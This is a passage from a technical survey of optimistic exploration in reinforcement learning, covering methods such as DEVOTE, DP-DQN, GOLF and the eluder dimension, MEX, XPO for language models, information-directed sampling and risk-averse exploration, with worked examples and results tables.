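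Taking the absolute value prevents positive and negative errors from cancelling. Without it, an action that leads equally often to states with errors of +1 and −1 would have an average error of zero, even though both states are unfamiliar.

Diaz-Bone and colleagues tested the separation alone by fixing a policy and learning its values in two simulated control tasks. In the task with a cart and pole, separate learning improved the estimates of both value and uncertainty. In the task with a running robot, the uncertainty estimates improved only for length scales of 2.5 or more.

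**Networks that stop adapting.** An exploring agent's training targets keep changing, because each place it visits becomes less interesting, and its networks can lose plasticity, the ability to keep learning. DEVOTE's partial resets, described in the previous section, move the weights of N and of the exploring policy halfway towards new random values every 250,000 steps. In the U-shaped maze, stronger resets led to more exploration. Inactive units only partly explain this, because moderate resets nearly eliminated them but still left much of the maze unexplored.

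### DEVOTE's experiments

All the methods in the comparison used Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an algorithm that trains a separate policy network and rewards it for keeping some randomness. The baselines, which did not include VBE, were SAC alone, SAC with RND, Thompson sampling with an ensemble and ReLU priors, and SOMBRL, which bases its bonus on uncertainty in a learned model of the environment. The original SOMBRL trains on experience simulated by that model, but in this comparison it trained on real experience.

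Each result is an average over five runs. The first three tasks had no rewards, and the score was the share of the space that the agent reached.

| Task | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deep-sea, 50 rows | 500,000 | DEVOTE matched the best baseline |
| Spiral maze | 5 million | DEVOTE reached the most, and RND failed |
| Running robot, range of speeds | 5 million | DEVOTE reached the most |
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 40 million | DEVOTE had the highest return, and of the baselines only RND solved the task |
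| Robot arm moving a cube | 40 million | DEVOTE had the highest return |

The last two tasks give frequent small rewards that teach a basic skill but lead to a dead end. In the maze, for instance, the robot earns reward for moving towards the goal, but a wall blocks the direct route. It receives a reward of 2,500 only if it finds the way round.

No baseline was consistently good. Thompson sampling did well in the spiral maze but helped little in the other two reward-free tasks. RND solved the robot maze, but with the robot arm it explored less than SAC alone.

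Removing parts of DEVOTE showed that resets mattered most in the spiral maze, where the unexplored region keeps moving, while the priors and separate learning mattered more for the running robot. Almost any random prior works in the deep-sea task because every state has its own input.

Diaz-Bone and colleagues chose the length scale for each task from four values after preliminary runs. The length scale strongly affected exploration in the spiral maze and with the running robot, where the best values were 1 and 7.5. Some of DEVOTE's lead may come from this tuning. They offer no guarantees, did not test DEVOTE on images, and expect their simple priors to limit it in tasks with more complex inputs.

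### Sampling values instead of adding a bonus

Vashishtha's October 2026 paper argues for posterior sampling (Thompson sampling) over explicit bonuses. An agent that uses upper bounds has to test every inferior branch until that branch's bound falls below the value of the best path. A sampling agent needs only a reasonable chance of drawing an optimistic value for the right path, and it then follows that draw for the whole episode.

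The proposed algorithm, DP-DQN, does this with one network. Before each episode, it trains the network on randomly weighted past transitions, together with 50 invented transitions that each have a random state, action, next state and reward. The agent then follows the network greedily until the episode ends.

The invented transitions receive an expected 4/(4 + N) of the total weight. If N were the number of stored transitions, their share would be 0.004% after 100,000 steps, and exploration would stop. DP-DQN instead increases N according to how surprising the transitions are, so thousands of predictable failures hardly reduce the share.

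On the deep-sea task with 20 rows, DP-DQN took 602 episodes on average to learn the optimal policy, while Bootstrapped DQN with random priors took 5,210. DP-DQN also used a twentieth of the computing time. With 50 rows and a larger network, it took 1,925 episodes.

The deep-sea comparison included no method with an explicit bonus, so these results do not show that sampling is better than a bonus. DP-DQN is also strongly optimistic, because its invented rewards average 0.5 per step and its invented transitions never end an episode, while a real episode can earn at most 0.99 in total. The invented transitions work much like the imaginary transitions to the Garden of Eden in Szita and Lőrincz's model.

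Vashishtha's tests confirm that this optimism is necessary. DP-DQN never found the treasure on the 20-row grid when its invented rewards averaged zero. It succeeded in every run when each invented reward was the highest of ten draws from the same distribution, which averages 1.54. In a six-state version of RiverSwim, rewards averaging zero were enough, but rewards averaging −1 left 80% of runs stuck at the small nearby reward.

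In another test, on a ten-state corridor, DP-DQN had 78% less regret than Bootstrapped DQN. However, the invented rewards in this test averaged 1 for the correct action and 0 for the wrong one, so the agent started with information about which action was correct.

The argument about inferior branches does not apply to the deep-sea task either. On the 50-row grid, as the first section showed, an optimistic agent that keeps exact values needs at most 50 episodes, while one that samples its values needs about 100.

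## When optimism is intractable or wasteful

The methods so far measure uncertainty with counts, widths or disagreement between networks. In a more general approach that needs none of these, the agent keeps every value function that fits its data and acts on the one that predicts the highest return.

### Keeping every function that fits

Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi (2021), in *Bellman Eluder Dimension*, turned this idea into an algorithm called GOLF. The designer supplies a class of candidate functions for each of the H steps of an episode, and the total reward of an episode is at most 1. In each episode, the agent does the following:

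1. Among the surviving candidates, it picks the one that predicts the highest value for the start state.
2. It plays that candidate's greedy policy for one episode and stores the transitions.
3. It computes each candidate's squared errors at every step, using targets that contain the candidate's own values for the next step. It discards a candidate if some other function fits the same targets better by more than a threshold β.

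The comparison in step 3 is needed because even a correct function has errors when the task is random. If an action leads equally often to states worth 0 and 1, the correct estimate of 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25 every time. No other function does better on average, so the agent keeps the correct one.

GOLF's regret over K episodes is of order H√(dβK), where d measures the complexity of the class and the threshold β grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. The theorem assumes that the class contains both the optimal values and the correct targets for any candidate's next-step values. For linear functions, the bound matches the best known rate.

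The proof first shows that, with high probability, the algorithm never discards the optimal function. The candidate it chooses is therefore optimistic, predicting at least the optimal value. Any regret must then come from the candidate's errors along the agent's path. Since the candidate fits all earlier data, the proof then has to bound how often a function can fit that data and still be badly wrong about the next step.

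### The eluder dimension

Russo and Van Roy introduced the eluder dimension in 2013 to measure this. A new input is ε-independent of earlier ones if two functions in the class differ by more than ε on it, even though the squares of their differences on the earlier inputs sum to at most ε². The eluder dimension at scale ε is the length of the longest sequence in which, for some ε′ ≥ ε, every input is ε′-independent of those before it. The d in GOLF's bound is based on the same idea, applied to errors between successive steps, and is no larger than the ordinary eluder dimension under the theorem's assumptions.

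Suppose there are 100 doors in a row. Every door from some unknown position onwards gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0, though possibly no door gives a reward. If doors 1 to 5 have given 0, door 6 could still give either 0 or 1, so it is independent of the first five. The same reasoning applies to each later door, so the sequence can include all 100 doors and the eluder dimension is 100. *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (Li, Foster and colleagues, 2021) gives this class of threshold functions as an example.

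If only door 100 pays, an optimistic agent can be this slow. Its most optimistic hypothesis at first is that every door pays, so all doors tie and it may open door 1. Its next hypothesis is that payment starts at door 2, and it may continue in this way through 99 empty doors. Opening door 100 first would have lost no reward, because that door pays if any door does.

For a table, the eluder dimension is at most the number of entries, and for linear functions it is roughly the number of features. For neural networks it can be far larger. For example, suppose a single ReLU unit gives an action a the value max(0, θ·a − ½), where θ and a are vectors of length 1 with 100 entries. The output is positive only if a lies within 60° of θ. In 100 dimensions there are more than a million directions at least 60° apart, and a reward of zero in one does not rule out a positive reward in any other. The eluder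 dimension is therefore at least about a million for a unit with 100 weights, and with 200 weights it is in the trillions.

Li and colleagues proved that this exponential growth can occur with ReLU units, as did Dong, Yang and Ma (2021) in *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*. GOLF's guarantee is then vacuous for any realistic run. For example, if d is a million and H and β are both 1, the bound exceeds the largest possible loss for the first million episodes.

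Some exploration problems are hard for every algorithm, not just optimistic ones. If only one direction in a million gives a reward, any algorithm has to search for it, and Dong and colleagues proved that finding the best action for a one-hidden-layer network can take exponentially many samples. They also proved that optimism can explore far more than necessary when the true reward is linear but the model class includes nonlinear alternatives. The optimistic agent has to rule out a hidden peak in one direction after another, even though following the slope of the reward would lead it to the best action.

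The ViOlin algorithm is designed to find only an approximate local maximum of the reward, which may be much worse than the best action. It does this by alternating between updating a model and taking the action with the highest predicted reward, and by training the model to predict the reward's slope and curvature.

The eluder dimension can also overstate the difficulty because it counts functions that the agent would quickly rule out. *Eluder dimension* (Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues, 2026) studied logistic models, which predict events such as clicks on adverts. If even the best advert has a click rate of about e^(−S), the eluder dimension can grow exponentially with S. Counting only functions close to the truth brings it back to roughly the number of features. The exponential factor then moves to a part of the regret bound that barely grows with time.

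However, the constants in the lower bound are so small that the growth is barely noticeable even at S = 40, a click rate of about one in 10^17 views. The result therefore does not show that the ordinary eluder dimension is a problem at realistic click rates.

### From a search to a training loss

Even when the eluder dimension is small, GOLF has to find the most promising surviving candidate. A candidate is a combination of one function per step, and each function's errors depend on the function chosen for the next step. With a million functions for each of ten steps, there are 10^60 combinations. The agent needs little data to choose between them, because the amount required grows with the natural logarithm of that number, which is only 138, but it cannot check them one by one.

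Jin and colleagues state that no efficient method exists for this search in general. The planning step is NP-hard in the worst case for OLIVE, a related algorithm that also picks the most optimistic candidate. LSVI-UCB avoids such a search by fitting one step at a time, but its guarantee requires a linear MDP.

Maximize to Explore (MEX), which Liu, Lu and colleagues proposed in 2023, replaces the hard threshold with a penalty. The agent chooses the function f that maximises

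(predicted value of the start state under f) − η × (excess squared error of f on the data).

Suppose one function predicts a value of 0.6 and fits as well as possible, while another predicts 0.9 with an excess error of 2. At η = 0.1 their scores are 0.6 and 0.7, so the agent acts on the second. If more data raises the second function's excess error to 4, its score falls to 0.5 and the agent switches to the first.

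Gradient descent can train a neural network on the MEX objective without a confidence set or separate bonus. MEX has a sublinear regret bound, but the proof assumes that the agent finds the objective's true maximum, which gradient descent does not guarantee. In simulated robot tasks with sparse rewards, practical versions of MEX did better than the standard algorithms they were built on.

### Optimism in language models

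Language models can use an even simpler version. In preference training, people or another model compare pairs of answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then makes the preferred answers more likely, with a penalty of strength λ for moving away from a reference model. For any reward r, the best policy π under this penalty satisfies

λ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) = r(y) − V

for every answer y, where V is the policy's average reward minus the penalty. Averaging over answers from the reference model gives

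V − (average reward of the reference model's answers) = −λ × (average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y))).

A policy that makes the reference model's usual answers less likely corresponds to a reward function under which a larger improvement over that model is possible. Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO), by Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), adds one term to the DPO loss that lowers the probability of those answers. Like the value term in MEX, this term favours the most optimistic explanation of the data.

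This can matter a great deal when the best answers are rare. Suppose λ = 0.1, one answer is worth 1, and all others are worth 0. If the reference model gives the good answer once in 22,000 samples, the best policy would give it about half the time. But a model that only samples from its current policy needs about 22,000 samples, on average, to produce it once. Xie and colleagues proved that XPO can learn efficiently under certain conditions even if the reference model rarely gives good answers. In their preliminary experiments, it needed less preference data than versions of DPO that do not explore deliberately.

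*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) argues that existing bonuses can fail to produce optimism because they push a model towards answers its reference model already favours. The paper's corrected bonus did better than existing ones on preference tasks with several models.

Other experiments from 2025 used explicit novelty bonuses for mathematical and other reasoning problems:

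- *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* gave a UCB-style bonus to final answers that the model had rarely produced. Accuracy rose, and the model's answers lost less of their variety during training.
- *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* rewarded answers whose internal representations differed from earlier ones. On a set of competition problems, a model with seven billion parameters solved as many within 80 attempts as the same model did within 256 after ordinary training.

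These results support rewarding novelty in language models, but the experiments do not test whether a valid upper bound would do better than a rough measure of novelty.

### A bad action worth taking

Optimism can be wasteful even when the confidence bounds are valid and there are only three actions. *The End of Optimism?* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2016) gives an example in which each action's average reward is a weighted sum of two features. The agent knows the features but not the weights, which are 1 and 0, and the reward noise has variance 1.

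| Arm | Features | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0 |
| C | (0.99, 0.02) | 0.99 |

Arm A is best, but C's average reward is so close that comparing the two directly takes a very long time. C's average reward is 0.99w₁ + 0.02w₂, and the agent soon learns from playing A that w₁ is about 1, so C can be better only if w₂ is above 0.5. B's average reward is w₂, so the agent can rule out C by playing B to check that w₂ is below 0.5. This takes far less data than measuring a difference of 0.01.

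An optimistic agent does not do this. It stops playing B once B's upper bound falls below 1, A's known value, because B then cannot be the best arm. At that point w₂ could still be above 0.5, so C's upper bound is above 1. The agent keeps playing C, which reveals very little about w₂ because C's weight on the second feature is only 0.02.

The table gives the approximate cost of ruling out C in a run of T steps, using the smallest radius that works in the long run and ignoring random variation in the estimates.

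| Strategy | Tries of B | Tries of C | Reward lost when T is a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use B to learn w₂ | 8 ln T | none | 110 |
| Optimism | 2 ln T | 15,000 ln T | 2,100 |

Moving C closer to A makes the ratio arbitrarily large. If C's features are (0.999, 0.002), the long-run regret of optimism is ten times higher, while that of using B stays the same. Thompson sampling has the same problem, because after a moderate number of tries it almost never draws weights that make B look best.

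Lattimore and Szepesvári proved that their strategy achieves the lowest possible long-run regret. The strategy tries a few arms to estimate the gaps between them, then calculates how often to play each arm to rule out the alternatives with the least regret. If the estimates later prove wrong, it discards its data and switches to UCB. They call it "extraordinarily naive" and do not recommend it for practical use.

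### Paying for information

Information-directed sampling, which Russo and Van Roy proposed in 2014, weighs the reward an agent expects to lose against what it expects to learn. At each step it chooses the probabilities of its actions to minimise

(expected loss)² / (expected information about the best action).

Suppose the agent in the three-armed example expects to lose 0.001 per step by always playing A, because C might be better. If one try of B gives 1 unit of information, one try of C gives 0.02², or 0.0004. When the agent plays B with probability p and A otherwise, the ratio of squared expected loss to information is about (0.001 + p)²/p. Its minimum is 0.004, at p = 0.001. The best mixture of A and C has a ratio of about 0.1, so the agent plays A and tries B about once in 1,000 steps.

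*Indexed Minimum Empirical Divergence-Based Algorithms for Linear Bandits* (2024) reports simulations of this example. LinUCB, an optimistic algorithm, and Thompson sampling had much higher regret than the paper's own method. One version of that method performed about as well as information-directed sampling. The paper suggests this is because its rule approximates the same ratio.

The decision-estimation coefficient, from Foster and colleagues in 2021, extends this trade-off to general classes of tasks without requiring a prior distribution. Imagine that the agent chooses a distribution over policies, and an opponent then chooses the true task from the class. The agent's score is

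(regret) − γ × (how much the resulting data differ from what the agent's current model predicts).

The coefficient is the lowest score the agent can guarantee against every possible task. If it is small, the agent can lose a lot of reward only when it also learns a lot. In the example with 100 doors, opening door 100 causes no regret in any possible task, so the coefficient is zero even though the eluder dimension is 100. Li and colleagues describe a small coefficient as necessary and sufficient for learning with a reasonable amount of data.

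Neither approach removes the computational problem. Information-directed sampling needs an estimate of how much each action would reveal, and the decision-estimation coefficient requires solving a minimax problem over all tasks in the class.

Optimism also does much better in the worst case than in the three-armed example's long run. With C 0.01 below A, an optimistic agent loses at most about 118 over 10,000 steps, compared with about 74 for the strategy that uses B. If the gap between A and C is smaller, each mistake loses less. The most damaging gap over T steps gives a loss of order √T, apart from logarithms, and no algorithm can guarantee a better rate for linear bandits in general. Lattimore and Szepesvári acknowledge that optimism and Thompson sampling are both close to optimal by this standard. The variance-based version of UCBVI also matches the worst-case rate for tabular problems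 in long runs.

Optimism is near-optimal in the worst case, so it is hard to improve on across a whole class of tasks, but a method that uses the structure of a particular task can still do far better on that task.

### Optimism about rewards and costs

An agent that seeks out unfamiliar states may enter dangerous ones. McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, treat danger as a separate cost with a limit. Their method, ORAC, explores with an upper bound on reward and a lower bound on cost:

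(upper bound on reward) − λ × (lower bound on cost).

Here the weight λ rises when the estimated cost exceeds the limit and falls when it is below the limit. The estimate covers the worst outcomes rather than the average, so it reflects rare accidents.

The lower bound on cost addresses the opposite failure, in which an agent is too cautious to find a safe route. In a small maze, a short path has a cost of 2 without a guard and 20 with one, while a longer path always has a cost of 4. The short path meets the limit of 5 on average but not in the worst cases.

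| Agent | Found the long path, guard present 15% of the time | Found it, guard present 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores rare accidents | 0% | 0% |
| Cautious, without optimism | 60% | 30% |
| ORAC | 100% | 80% |

The results come from ten runs per setting. The first agent always took the short path, while the cautious agent sometimes got stuck and took neither. In a simulation of heating and cooling a building, ORAC's average reward was −1,299, compared with −1,418 for the cautious agent. In the worst 5% of cases, ORAC's cost was 703 and the cautious agent's was 700, both below the limit of 720. ORAC's gains on two standard navigation tasks were small, and in the harder one both agents exceeded the cost limit at the stricter safety setting.

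ORAC only partly resolves the safety objection. A low estimate of cost encourages the agent to try actions that may have a high cost, and McCarthy and colleagues state that they aim for a safe final policy and do not guarantee safety during training. If accidents during training are unacceptable, the agent needs a high estimate of cost instead. Some methods reject any action whose high estimate exceeds the limit, but they can explore too little and may require a safe policy to start from. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, a survey from August 2026, describes exploration with joint guarantees of stability, safety and efficient learning as an open problem.

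### Finding good behaviour without learning it

Better exploration is of little use if a network cannot learn from what the agent finds. Berseth (2025), in *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, compared the average return of an agent's policy with the average of the best 5% of episodes it had generated. A large gap suggests that the agent has found good behaviour but failed to learn it, while a small gap suggests that it needs better data. To compare tasks, he divided the gap by the improvement of the best episodes over the agent's initial policy:

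(best 5% − current policy) / (best 5% − initial policy).

Across several tasks, the best episodes scored two to three times as much as the policy. On five representative Atari games, the normalised gap was about 0.68 for DQN and PPO, so the policies achieved about a third of the improvement seen in their best episodes. The result was similar when Berseth counted only recent episodes, so forgetting old data does not explain the gap. In an easy simulated running task, the gap was close to zero.

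Adding RND's novelty bonus raised returns but also widened the gap. Larger networks widened it too. Berseth concludes that better exploration methods may bring little benefit until networks learn more effectively from changing data. This is consistent with DEVOTE's results in the spiral maze, where partially resetting the networks mattered more than the form of the uncertainty estimate.

However, luck alone can produce a large gap. If a policy has nothing left to learn but its returns are normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 50, its best 5% of episodes still average about 203. Random exploratory moves also lower the policy's average. In a simplified version of the game Breakout, DQN scored close to its best 5% of episodes once those moves were switched off.

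To check for luck, Berseth used deterministic games, where repeating the best sequence of actions reproduces its score, and still found large gaps. Luck in the environment therefore can't be the whole explanation, but each experiment used only four runs.

An agent can have a small gap and still have explored too little. An agent that has never found a reward has a gap of zero, because its best episodes are no better than the rest. In Private Eye, ordinary Sarsa(λ) never reached rewards as large as those the optimistic agent found, and learning better from its existing data could not have revealed them.
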